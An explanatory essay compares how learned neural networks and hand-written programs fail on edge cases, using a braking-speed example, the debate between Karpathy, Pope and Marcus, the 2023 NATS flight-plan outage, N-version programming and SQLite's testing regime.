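# Edge-case failure in deep learning compared with hand-written software

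## Edge cases in written and learned software

Software can be written by hand or learned from examples. In *hand-written software*, a programmer writes the rules as code, for instance that a cash machine must refuse a withdrawal larger than the balance. Software still counts as hand-written when people direct a tool that writes the code. To make a *learned system*, developers collect examples of inputs with the right outputs, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers in a very flexible formula until the formula reproduces the examples. These numbers are called parameters. The formula is now usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units and has anywhere from a few thousand to many billions of parameters. Deep learning is the training of networks with many such layers.

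Hand-written and learned software both tend to fail on inputs that nobody had in mind. An *edge case* is an input that is rare in use, or lies at the boundary of what the makers built the system for, and that needs different handling from ordinary inputs. An edge case for a payroll program might be an employee hired on 29 February, and one for a self-driving car might be a flooded street. A licence plate that no camera has read before is rare but is not an edge case, because the ordinary procedure can read it.

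The meaning of "edge case" has shifted among engineers of self-driving cars. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Philip Koopman draws on some 30 years of work on the safety of such cars and proposes that the term cover anything under-represented in the training data. By this definition, any error a car makes without an equipment defect is an edge-case failure. This is useful for an engineering team because it prevents them from excusing a failure as merely unusual. But the definition doesn't work for comparing learned and written software, because it makes learned systems fail on edge cases whatever the evidence, while written software, which has no training data, can never encounter one.

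### One small program, made three ways

Suppose a device in a car displays the highest speed from which the car can brake to a stop within 50 metres. Its only input is the grip of the road (the coefficient of friction), which is about 0.8 on dry asphalt, 0.5 on a wet road and 0.1 on ice.

A programmer who thinks only of sun and rain might write a rule with two branches: if the grip is 0.7 or more, show 100 km/h; otherwise show 80. A programmer who remembers some physics would write a formula instead, speed = √(2 × 9.81 × grip × 50), in metres per second. The learned version starts from two examples, 100 km/h at a grip of 0.8 and 80 km/h at 0.5, and fits a straight line through them: speed = 46.7 + 66.7 × grip. This is about the smallest learned system possible, with two parameters. The three programs give these speeds in km/h:

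| Road and grip | Two-branch rule | Formula | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, 0.8 | 100 | 101 | 100 |
| Damp, 0.65 | 80 | 91 | 90 |
| Wet, 0.5 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Ice, 0.1 | 80 | 36 | 53 |
| Faulty sensor, −0.02 | 80 | error, program stops | 45 |

On ice, the two-branch rule uses its rain branch, and a driver who trusted the display would need a quarter of a kilometre to stop. The formula is correct on ice even if its author never considered ice. When the sensor fails and reports negative grip, the formula tries to take the square root of a negative number. In a language such as Python, this raises an error that halts the program unless other code catches it. The halt is inconvenient but warns that something is wrong.

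The fitted line does well on the damp road, which lies between its two examples. This is interpolation, and people use learned systems because it lets them handle cases like the damp road without anyone writing a rule for them. On ice, which lies beyond the examples, the line gives 53 km/h, a speed from which the car would need about 112 metres to stop. For the faulty sensor it gives 45 km/h, with no sign that anything is wrong. A real network fits a curve to thousands or millions of examples, so it can be very accurate among them, but training does not constrain the curve beyond them. Networks that label pictures behave in much the same way. They usually end in a step that turns raw scores into percentages adding up to 100 over a fixed list of labels, so a picture of something not on the list still gets a label. Engineers read the top percentage as the network's confidence, and Communications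 of the ACM names over-confidence as a major problem of deep networks as developers build them today.

Either kind of software can have a *fallback*, a simpler or exact procedure that takes over when the main one is out of its range or fails a check. The fitted line needs only one extra rule, which is to use the formula if the grip is below 0.5 or above 0.8. This fix is easy because the input is a single number and the range of the examples is obvious. Nobody can write that check in one line for camera images, and there is no formula to fall back on, because physics has an equation for calculating speed from grip but none for recognizing "wet road" from pixels. The example therefore makes written code look better than it would on a task with no known formula.

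### Rare, shifted and adversarial inputs

Discussions of edge cases often group together inputs that are unexpected for different reasons. Some are rare but come from the same distribution of inputs that the system has always received. Koopman compares them to lottery prizes. Someone who recorded the outcomes of a million Powerball tickets would probably find no million-dollar prize among them, let alone the grand prize, whose odds are 1 in 292,201,338. The record would be a fair sample but would lack the payouts that matter most. In driving, spilled oil or sand occasionally makes a dry road slippery. Koopman expects driving to have a heavy tail, meaning that there are so many kinds of rare event that their combined risk is too large to ignore.

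Even a properly drawn random sample can miss most kinds of rare event. Suppose there are a thousand kinds, each making up one input in 100,000, so that together they are 1% of traffic. A random sample of 10,000 inputs will, on average, contain about 95 of these kinds and miss the other 905.

A rare input can also consist entirely of familiar things. In Koopman's example, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, and the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is instead a construction worker holding a loose pole with the same sign on it, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any decent training set includes pedestrians, poles and signs, but the correct action depends on how they are combined. Twenty yes-or-no features of a street scene allow more than a million combinations.

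A *distribution shift*, by contrast, is a difference between the mix of inputs in training or testing and the mix in use. A self-driving car trained only on sunny days encounters one when it first drives in rain. Koopman pictures training data as two clusters of points, one from dry days and one from wet days. A damp road falls between the clusters, and a network might treat it as wholly dry or wholly wet. A frozen road lies far outside both, and the training examples give no basis for any response to it.

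Finally, an adversary searches for inputs that make the system fail. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) shows a picture of a sloth that a network labels correctly with more than 99% confidence. The picture is then changed by at most 0.0078 per pixel, in a calculated pattern that a person can't see and no camera would produce by accident. The same network labels the changed picture a race car, again with more than 99% confidence.

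Searching for failures is useful even when nobody is attacking the system. Kohli and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained a second model to predict which situations would make a simulated agent fail, then tested the agent on those. This found failures in minutes that random testing would have taken days to find or missed altogether. Agents that navigated mazes as well as humans on average failed completely on some surprisingly simple mazes, which random sampling almost never produced. Such a search shows that failing inputs exist, but how often users will encounter them depends on the *operational profile*, which is how often each kind of input occurs in actual use.

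### What counts as a failure

Kohli and colleagues write that "from a programmer's perspective," a bug is any behaviour inconsistent with the *specification*, which is a statement of the correct output for every permitted input. The formula is a specification for the speed device at any grip above zero. The device's reading of 53 km/h on ice counts as a mistake only because it differs from the speed the formula gives.

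Most learned systems do jobs for which no complete specification exists. Pei, Wang and colleagues argue in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning* that completely specifying correct driving would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver, which they consider impractical. Testers then need some other *test oracle*, which is any means of judging whether an output is right. An oracle can be a specification, a second program, a person who looks at the picture, or a later observation, such as tomorrow's temperature reading for checking today's forecast.

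Pei and colleagues use partial properties as their oracle. A slight change of lighting must not change the label of an image, and background noise must not change the words that a speech recogniser returns. Such checks are easy to apply because nobody has to know the right answer, only that two answers should agree. But they can miss errors. "More grip never means a lower speed" is a true property of the speed device, and the fitted line satisfies it everywhere, even on ice, where the line is wrong.

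No single steering angle is correct for a given stretch of road, so the test oracle in DeepTest, one of the tools that Pei and colleagues describe, allows a margin of error. DeepTest adds rain or fog to a road scene and squares the difference between the network's new steering angle and the human driver's. It counts a failure if the result exceeds λ times the network's average squared error on the unaltered scenes. A small λ flags harmless variation as error and a large one misses real errors, so the number of reported failures depends partly on the λ that the testers chose.

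A written program with a strict specification can have thousands of recorded bugs, many of them trivial, while a network without a specification has none, because nobody can say for certain which of its outputs are wrong. Bug counts based on different oracles are therefore not comparable. Two systems must be tested on the same inputs and judged by the same oracle before anyone can say which fails more.

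### What a test can guarantee

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1969 that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence. He was describing a limit of *enumerated testing*, which checks a system on a finite list of chosen or generated inputs. Such testing can show the absence of bugs if the list includes every possible input. If the speed device reads grip to two decimals between 0 and 1, it has 101 possible inputs, and a tester can check them all in an afternoon. A photograph has far too many possible variations to list. Mathematical proof can cover a whole range of inputs at once, but in 2019 Kohli and colleagues found that the methods did not scale easily to modern networks.

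What a random test can give is a statement about frequency. Draw n inputs independently from the same mix that the system will meet in use, and let p be its true error rate on that mix. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result of probability theory, bounds the chance that the measured rate misses p by t or more: it is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Set this chance equal to a small number d and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − d, measured and true error then lie within

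√( ln(2/d) / (2n) )

of each other. For n = 10,000 and d = 0.05 that is the square root of 3.69/20,000, or about 1.4 percentage points. The margin shrinks slowly, and a margin of a tenth of a point would take some 1.8 million test inputs. (When a test turns up no failure at all, the rule of three gives a much tighter bound.)

The derivation does not depend on how the program was made, so the guarantee holds for written code as well as for networks. It requires that nobody has tuned the system on the test inputs and that the mix of inputs is the same in testing and in use. Pei and colleagues call the second condition a fundamental assumption of machine learning, under which what a network learns from a representative dataset should carry over to other data from the same source. Under a distribution shift, the guarantee no longer holds. The new error may be higher or lower, and the old test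 puts no limit on it. For example, image classifiers lose accuracy even on new photographs that researchers collected to resemble the old ones.

Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only average error. A system might fail on 1% of ordinary inputs and on half the inputs in a special class that makes up 0.1% of traffic. Its overall error would be 0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 50%, or 1.05%. A second system with the same error rate on ordinary inputs but no failures on the special class would have an overall error of 1.00%. The difference of 0.05 points is much smaller than the 1.4-point margin of a 10,000-input test, which would contain about ten inputs from the special class. The two systems would therefore look alike on the test, even though one fails on half of the inputs that somebody may care about most.

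The remedy is to test the class by itself. Ten thousand inputs from the class would put its error at 50%, give or take 1.4 points, and the operational profile then determines how much weight to give the class. But that profile can change. If the class grew from 0.1% of traffic to 10%, perhaps because the operator moved the service to another city, the overall error would rise from 1.05% to 5.9% even though the model's parameters stayed the same.

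### The case for learning

Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's work on self-driving, made the best-known case for learned software in his 2017 essay "Software 2.0". Tenstorrent's *Andrej Karpathy on Building the Software 2.0 Stack* contains the abstract of a talk on the same theme. Humans write the code in Software 1.0, while optimisation produces it in Software 2.0, so developers shift their attention from designing algorithms to curating large, varied and clean datasets. On this view, developers handle an edge case by adding more examples to the dataset rather than another branch to the code.

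In a later restatement, reproduced by Willison (2025), Karpathy makes the stronger claim that people can now produce programs they could never hope to write by hand. They state an objective, such as accuracy at classifying images, and gradient descent finds a network that meets it by making many small parameter changes that each improve the score. Karpathy adds that the approach works best where a machine can check the result. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* quotes the short form, that the old software automates what people can specify and the new software automates what they can verify. A system can improve through practice if attempts take few resources, can be repeated and can be scored automatically.

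The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel most clearly extended this reasoning from the tasks software can do to inputs that nobody foresaw when he interviewed Karpathy in October 2025. He presented it as an argument that people make. According to this argument, much of the decade that self-driving took went into giving cars robust perception and enough common sense to cope with scenes slightly outside their training, such as a person waving traffic down the road. The argument is that a model with some general understanding needs no special training for such a scene, and that large models now come with that understanding.

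Karpathy did not fully agree, and doubted that anyone was getting "magical generalization" out of the box. He describes progress as a "march of nines", in which a demonstration that works 90% of the time is the first nine and each further one (99%, 99.9%) takes the same amount of work again. In five years at Tesla, his team got through two or three nines. *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025) records the same idea as a programmer's joke, "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()", meaning that a demonstration needs only one successful run, while a product needs every run to succeed. Karpathy had already acknowledged in his 2017 essay that learned programs can fail silently. He claims that learned software can do tasks that written rules cannot, but does not promise that it will handle rare cases without extra work.

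Quintin Pope makes a bolder argument for robustness in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, uses computer security as a guide to how hard it will be to give AI systems the values their makers intend. Pope replies that machine learning is far less brittle than security. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a transformer, the type of network behind language models, hardly reduces performance, whereas swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense or a security hole. Researchers can also join parts of different models without retraining, or add and subtract the parameter changes from separate training runs to give a model skills or remove them. Pope adds that larger models learn faster and are more robust.

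Most of this evidence is about damage to the program, whereas in an edge case the program is intact and the input is unusual. A program can tolerate damage and still fail on such an input. Changing the slope of the fitted line by 1% moves no speed in the table by more than about half a km/h, but the line is still more than 17 km/h too high on ice. Pope's remark about scale applies more directly to unforeseen inputs, and it can be tested by measurement.

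Pope also separates ordinary inputs from hostile ones. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers switch to whatever still works. A training method that succeeds 99% of the time keeps succeeding at that rate, because no opponent is adapting to it. Pope's example is the ChatGPT of 2023, which stayed within its makers' intended bounds in the vast majority of ordinary conversations, but which a clever prompter could quickly push outside them. The distinction is sound, and a failure rate should not be inferred from a list of adversarial examples. But the agents of Kohli and colleagues failed in simple mazes even though no attacker was adapting to them.

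It is tempting to treat adversarial examples as ordinary bugs. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on such examples, *Ironing Out the Squiggles*

 weighs the comparison: a hastily written program that passes its tests will also have bugs where the tests did not reach. The comparison strains at one point. An adversarial example made for one network often fools others too, and even draws the same wrong label from them, which is hard to explain if each network has only its own accidental quirks.

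### The replies of Marcus and Koopman

In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* (2024), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks are poor at handling outliers, while symbolic systems, programs that apply explicit rules to variables, have always been good at it. The argument goes back to his work with Steven Pinker in the 1990s on the English past tense. A rule that adds "-ed" works for any verb, even a newly invented one, as in Pinker's example "outgorbacheved". A system that relies on similarity to known verbs has little basis for inflecting such a verb. In experiments published in 1998, Marcus found that small networks generalised modestly near their training examples but went systematically wrong far from them. A calculator, by contrast, uses the same multiplication procedure even for numbers that nobody has ever multiplied.

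Marcus applies this to a crash in which a driver-assistance system met an overturned double trailer. Koopman, whom Marcus quotes, explained that the system had not trained on pictures of one and so could not identify it. Marcus would prefer a general rule against running into big things. But that rule needs a "big thing" as its input, and something has to extract that from the camera image. Marcus had conceded this in Nautilus in 2018, writing that nobody would still use a set of rules for speech recognition. He also wrote that nobody would build a web browser by supervised learning from logged keystrokes and the screens that followed. The calculator is the most favourable case for written software because its complete specification fits on a page, but much written code is more like the two-branch rule.

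Marcus also warns, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), that a model that solves small versions of a puzzle may mislead people into believing it has found the general solution. Newer models have replaced the ones tested in that article, but the warning does not depend on their scores. The fitted line would likewise pass any test made up only of dry, damp and wet roads.

Koopman sees two obstacles to fixing edge cases by collecting data on them and retraining. There are, for practical purposes, endless kinds of edge case, and retraining on a known one does not always fix it, possibly because it is hard to work out which data would change unwanted behavior in a network that runs all the way from camera to steering. Robotaxi companies therefore keep people on call as a fallback. This works only if the car requests help before it acts, and Koopman warns that learned systems tend to be overconfident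 on precisely these inputs. Human drivers also encounter unfamiliar situations, but they often notice that something is wrong and slow down.

The two sides make testable predictions. If the advocates of learning are right, a learned system should beat a written one on tasks that resist explicit rules, both on average and on the rare classes, given the same inputs. Larger models with more varied training should also lose less accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. If Marcus is right, a learned system's errors should increase with distance from its training examples, while a written rule that covers the whole domain stays accurate. Koopman's account adds that the network's confidence should stay high as its errors increase, so a fallback triggered by low confidence will often not start. It would count against Marcus if a written program failed well inside the domain its rules were written for, and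 more heavily if a network stayed as accurate as the written rule on inputs more extreme than any in its training data.

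## The flight plan that stopped Britain's automatic flight processing in 2023

On 28 August 2023, a bank holiday Monday, a valid flight plan stopped a hand-written program called FPRSA-R (Flight Plan Reception Suite Automated – Replacement). The program prepares flight plans for the controllers at NATS, the company that runs en-route air traffic control over the UK. The plan was for a French Bee flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly, and it was well within the range of inputs that the program's rules covered. According to NATS, FPRSA-R had processed more than 15 million plans since September 2018 without causing any delays.

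An airline files a compact route that names some waypoints, which are fixed points on the map with codes of three or five letters, and some airways, which work like numbered roads. Eurocontrol, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, checks the plan and adds a full list of the waypoints along the way. FPRSA-R receives both versions in one message and has to extract the British part of the route. It finds the entry and exit points in the full list, then looks for the same codes in the filed route.

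### How the search went wrong

In the full list, this flight entered UK airspace at APSOV and left it at SITET. FPRSA-R found APSOV in the filed route, then searched backwards from the end for SITET. SITET was missing because the airline had filed that stretch as an airway without naming every point on it. A plan need not name the exit point, and the programmers had allowed for this by having the software try the next point after a missing exit, and then the next.

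| Point in the full list | Is the code in the filed route? |
|---|---|
| SITET, the exit from UK airspace | No |
| ETRAT, the next point | No |
| DVL, Deauville in France | Yes, but there it means Devil's Lake, North Dakota |
| LGL, further into France (the search never got this far) | Yes |

More than 3,000 waypoints share a code with another one. International standards keep such pairs far apart, and these two are about 4,000 nautical miles apart. But FPRSA-R compared only the letters, so it identified the waypoint in North Dakota as the aircraft's exit from British airspace, almost six hours before the aircraft was due to enter it. No part of the route could match that order, so the software raised a critical exception (an error it could not handle) and stopped.

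NATS found that at least six things had to be true at once:

1. The route contained two waypoints with the same code.
2. Both lay outside UK airspace, one before it and one after it.
3. The later one was close enough to the UK exit for the search to reach it.
4. The filed route named the earlier one.
5. The filed route did not name the later one.
6. The filed route did not name the UK exit point.

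If any one of these six conditions had been absent, the system would have processed the plan. If the airline had named SITET, for example, the search would have ended at once. French Bee had flown from Los Angeles to Paris before, but the exact track changes from day to day and had never met all six conditions. As with Koopman's pedestrian with a hand on a stop sign, the parts of the plan were ordinary and only their combination was unusual.

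### The rule that the coding left out

NATS had foreseen the problem, and its early guide to translating routes included a step that would have handled this plan. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, used the guide to draw up its detailed requirements but left the step out of the code. These findings come from the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel carried out for the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority. Frequentis told the panel that the coding had proved more complex than expected. If the code had included the step, the software would have ignored any match before the UK entry point, so it would have skipped Devil's Lake and gone on to LGL.

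The specification covered the edge case, but the program did not follow it. This counts against Marcus's confidence in written rules, although the fault lay in the coding rather than the rules. Unlike a calculator's one-page specification, the NATS guide had many steps, and NATS had not turned each step into a formal requirement that somebody would check.

The tests did not reveal the gap either. NATS and Frequentis checked the output of the whole process on large volumes of historic and simulated flight plans, none of which had all six attributes.

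In June 2024 a NATS engineer rebuilt the original 2018 system in a simulator and gave it the French Bee plan. The old version lacked the same rule, but it had a separate check that treated an exit before the entry as an error, so it sent the plan to a person and carried on with the next one. Frequentis had dropped this check in 2021, when it rewrote the search code for a change to the airspace that NATS controls from Prestwick. NATS had not known that the check existed, so it could not have noticed its removal. Its acceptance tests for the rewrite included more than 400,000 flight plans, some with other arrangements of duplicate waypoints, but again none had all six attributes.

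### Two computers with the same program

FPRSA-R had a backup on separate hardware, with its own power supply and data feed, to protect against a broken computer or a failed connection. But the backup ran the same software, so when it took over the French Bee plan, it ran the same search and stopped at the same point. Both systems were down within 20 seconds of the plan's arrival.

Restarting FPRSA-R did not help, because the message switch that feeds it keeps each plan in a queue until FPRSA-R confirms that it has processed it. FPRSA-R never confirmed this plan, so the switch sent it again after every restart. The engineers had put new messages on hold but did not know that this one was still pending, and the log did not identify the plan responsible. They called Frequentis after four hours. About 20 minutes later its engineers had the pending messages moved aside, and automatic processing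 resumed at 14:27, almost six hours after it had stopped.

The designers meant the system to stop when it could not process a plan safely. NATS argues that the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many, and that halting with an alarm was safer than passing wrong data to controllers. The fallback was a four-hour store of processed plans, plus staff who could type in about 60 new ones an hour. FPRSA-R handles 700 to 800 an hour at busy times. NATS had to restrict traffic, but it recorded no safety incident.

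The panel accepted that the operation had stayed safe but concluded that the system should have been able to set aside the message that caused the failure. Frequentis agreed, with hindsight, that the design should not have let the backup receive data that had just stopped the primary system.

UK airspace handled 5,592 flights that day, about 2,000 fewer than forecast. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL’s August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025) reports more than 1,600 cancellations. The disruption affected over 700,000 passengers, about 300,000 of them through cancellations and 95,000 through delays of more than three hours. Traffic restrictions lasted from 11:00 to 18:03, but some travellers did not get home until the following weekend. The panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

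### Would a different program have helped?

NATS uses different software in the main and backup systems for its most safety-critical functions, such as radar and radio. It told the panel that the cost of developing and approving a second program was the main obstacle to doing this more widely. Neither NATS nor Frequentis knew of any air traffic organisation that did it for flight plans.

The general form of the idea is *N-version programming*. Separate teams write N programs from one specification, every program runs on every input, and the system uses the majority answer. The benefit depends on whether the programs fail independently. Suppose each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures are independent, any given pair fails together on one input in a million, and the majority vote is wrong on about three in a million. If each pair instead shares a tenth of its failing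 inputs, the vote can be wrong on up to three in 10,000, or 100 times as often.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification. Each version ran on a million test inputs, according to Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level, though only for the problem they had set.

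*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), a follow-up study of the faults themselves, reports that the versions were extremely reliable individually, but that several failed on the same input much more often than expected. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes, and others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same awkward inputs. This suggests that programmers working separately tend to find the same edge cases hard. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the 1986 experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

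Despite the experiment's result, a second program can still help, because a vote corrects the failures that the versions do not share. NATS had a suitable program in its archive, the 2018 build, which would have sent the French Bee plan to a person and kept running, although it would have needed updating for the 2021 airspace changes. Cost may also matter less in future. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write and that people are again experimenting with many versions. But versions written by a single model may well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 people.

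### What 15 million clean runs prove

Let p be the chance that a flight plan, drawn at random from ordinary traffic, stops the system. The chance that n independent plans all get through is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes, so one can ask at what p a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is very close when p is small. The result is called the *rule of three* and states that after n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

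For 15 million runs without a failure, the bound on the failure rate is 2 in 10 million. Hoeffding's inequality, which has to hold for any error rate, would give a margin of 3.5 in 10,000 for the same number of runs. NATS handles about 3 million plans a year, so even a rate of 2 in 10 million would mean 0.6 failures a year, or one every 20 months. On the day before the incident, nobody could have ruled out that rate from the record alone.

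The bound also assumes that the runs are independent and that the program stays the same. Flight plans are not independent, since airlines fly much the same routes every day, and not all 15 million ran on the code that failed. If the 2021 rewrite went live in the middle of that year, it had processed about 6.5 million plans, and the bound rises to roughly 1.4 failures a year. NATS still counts from 2018, because no plan with the six attributes arrived in the earlier years either. That is reasonable for estimating how often such a plan arrives, but it gives no information about other faults the rewrite may have introduced.

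Systems on which lives directly depend would need an unmanageable amount of testing. A common target for catastrophic failures in civil aviation is one in a billion flying hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000 of them. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method avoids this problem. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate at which testers find bugs, also need far too much testing.

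Running several versions does not solve the problem, because someone would first have to show that they fail independently. If each of two versions fails in one hour out of 100,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail together in one hour out of 10 billion. An experiment to confirm that rate would have to run for at least 10 billion hours.

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), approached the question from the other side and asked what a clean record justifies expecting next. Suppose that nothing is known about the failure rate beforehand, so that every rate counts as equally likely. After a time t without failure, the chance of getting through a further time s is then

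t / (t + s)

When s = t, this probability is one half. Five years without a failure therefore give a 50% chance of another five, and 99% confidence in the next five would require 495 years without a failure.

Other evidence, such as the maker's record on similar products, can raise these odds. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could make up a gap of several orders of magnitude. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most demanding class of systems, but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

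The same arithmetic applies to neural networks and to the number of miles a self-driving car must drive before anyone can call it safe.

### Testing combinations on purpose

Rare combinations are about as rare in realistic test data as in real traffic. If each of the six attributes occurred independently in one in ten plans, all six would occur together in one in a million. A test with 400,000 plans would have only a one-in-three chance of including such a plan.

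In *combinatorial testing*, the tester lists the attributes an input can have, picks a number such as two or six, and builds a set of tests in which every combination of values for any two (or any six) attributes occurs at least once. The right number depends on how many factors it takes to cause a failure. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo of the US standards institute NIST examined this in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), using failure records from medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. One or two factors were enough to trigger most of the failures, and none needed more than six. The FPRSA-R failure needed six, so tests of pairs or triples could easily have missed it.

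Testing every combination of an input's 30 yes/no attributes would take 2³⁰ tests, or more than a billion. There are 593,775 ways to choose six of the 30 attributes, and each group of six has 2⁶ = 64 settings, which makes about 38 million six-way settings. Covering them all takes far fewer than 38 million tests, because each test gives a value to all 30 attributes and so covers one setting in every group, or one sixty-fourth of the total.

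Even if a coin flip sets each attribute, 1,200 tests would probably cover every six-way setting. Any particular setting has a 63/64 chance of being absent from one test, so its chance of being absent from all 1,200 is (63/64)¹²⁰⁰, or about 6 in a billion. Across 38 million settings, the expected number missed is 0.24. These tests may cover more settings than hundreds of thousands of realistic plans because a coin flip makes rare attributes as frequent as common ones.

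The list of attributes is hard to draw up. Anyone who knows aviation might include "two waypoints share a code", but "the later one lies just beyond the UK exit" would occur only to somebody who knew how the search worked or had read the NATS guide closely. The tester also has to leave out impossible combinations, since a route without duplicate codes cannot have a duplicate near the exit. Each test needs an oracle, a way to tell whether the result is correct, because a wrongly extracted route is harder to notice than a program that stops. Fuzzing avoids the list by generating huge numbers of inputs, but it is not guaranteed to reach a given combination.

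### The repair

NATS first installed a filter upstream of FPRSA-R to catch any plan that met the known conditions, and trained its operators to recover quickly if one got through. On the night of 18–19 September it installed a code change from Frequentis. The software now cannot search back past the UK entry point for an exit, so it cannot match a duplicate from earlier in the flight. NATS (2023) had already announced on 6 September that it had a solution "to avoid any possible recurrence".

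That is a fair description of this fault. The new rule applies to every duplicate before the entry point, including those in plans that no airline has filed yet. Koopman complained that retraining a learned system on a known edge case does not always fix it. Here the engineers could find the exact step that went wrong, state the conditions that led to it and rule them out.

The rule does not address other faults, so if a different message raises a critical exception, the primary system can still pass it to a backup running the same software. In July 2024, after learning about the 2021 rewrite, the panel welcomed the regulator's plan to ensure that FPRSA-R could keep running through errors nobody had specified in advance. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Addendum* (2026) lists all 34 of the panel's recommendations as complete or built into continuing practice. The recommendation on software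 diversity asked NATS to review its policy but did not require it to install a second program. Because the patch changed the code, the 15 million earlier plans also no longer count as clean runs of the current program.

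## SQLite and FFmpeg: bugs that survived heavy testing

Few programs get as much testing as SQLite, a small hand-written database engine that runs in most mobile phones and web browsers. It has about 156,000 lines of code and 590 times as much test code, about 92 million lines. One test suite runs about 2.4 million cases, and a longer run before each release has about 248 million. Another suite sends 7.2 million queries to SQLite and four other database engines and compares the answers. SQLite's developers also cause failures on purpose. They make an operation's first request for memory fail, then the second, and so on until the operation finishes without a failure.

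The developers also use *fuzzing*, automatic testing with huge numbers of generated or mutated inputs. They say in one place that their main fuzzer runs about one billion inputs a day, and in another about 500 million. The lower figure fits their description of the set-up better, since 16 processor cores running 400 inputs a second each would get through about 550 million a day.

### What coverage measures

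A test suite can only find faults in code that it runs, so testers measure how much of a program their tests reach. SQLite's developers explain the measures with one line of the language C:

`if( a>b && c!=25 ){ d++; }`

The line adds 1 to d if a is greater than b and c is anything but 25.

| Measure | What the tests must achieve | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | The line runs at least once | Any one test |
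| Branch coverage | Each comparison comes out both true and false | a ≤ b; a > b with c = 25; a > b with c ≠ 25 |
| MC/DC | Each condition, changed alone, changes the result | The same three, with c ≠ 25 in the first |

*Statement coverage* is the share of lines that run at least once. One test covers this line, even if d never changes. *Branch coverage* is the share of yes/no decision points that tests have taken in both directions. The compiled line has two decision points, one for each comparison, and it skips the comparison with 25 if a is not greater than b, so full branch coverage requires three tests.

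*MC/DC* (modified condition/decision coverage) also requires each condition to affect the result on its own. In C this adds little to branch coverage, except where one comparison checks several flags at once. If a line checks whether flag A or flag B is on, a test with both flags off and a test with only A on are enough for branch coverage. MC/DC requires a third test with only B on.

The core of SQLite has 100% branch coverage and 100% MC/DC. A neural network has hardly any branches of this kind, so researchers have had to look for other measures. Full coverage doesn't make a program correct, because it records which way each decision went, not whether that was right. Suppose the line above should have said a ≥ b. With b = 2, tests with a = 1 and a = 3 can cover every branch and give the same results for both versions. Only a test with a = b can distinguish them. SQLite's developers have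 put 1,184 markers in the code for particular cases like this one that must be tested.

Coverage also misses any branch that nobody wrote. Two tests, one on a dry road and one on a wet road, cover both branches of the two-branch speed rule, but the rule is still wrong on ice. Frequentis could have covered every branch of FPRSA-R without testing the step it had left out.

### Queries with missing rows

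In *Testing Database Engines via Pivoted Query Synthesis*, Manuel Rigger and Zhendong Su (2020) tested SQLite and two larger engines, MySQL and PostgreSQL, for wrong answers. Most fuzzers look for crashes, so they miss a query that runs normally and returns the wrong rows. Comparing the answers of several engines helps only with the parts of the query language SQL that they share, since each engine has its own dialect. Rigger and Su developed a test oracle that needs to know only one row of the correct answer.

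Their tool, SQLancer, fills a small database with random data, picks a row and generates a random search condition. It then works out whether the condition is true for that row, which takes far less code than a whole database engine. If the condition is false, the tool puts NOT in front of it. If the result is unknown because a value is missing, the tool changes the condition to check for an unknown result. The final condition is always true for the chosen row, so if the engine doesn't return that row, it probably has a bug.

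In one test, the table held the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and NULL, which stands for a missing value. The query was meant to return every row whose value "is not 1". In SQLite's dialect this includes the row with NULL, but SQLite left it out because it used an index (a sorted list for quick lookup) that omitted missing values. It used that index because its code wrongly treated "is not 1" as ruling out missing values. The bug dated from 2013, and the developers classified it as critical.

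Rigger and Su found 99 real bugs in about three months. Of these, 65 were in SQLite, and the missing-row check found 46 of those. The test cases averaged fewer than four lines. SQLancer reached only 38.4% of SQLite's branches in a 24-hour run, but it found errors that a test suite with full coverage of the core had missed, because it combined features in unusual ways and could detect wrong answers.

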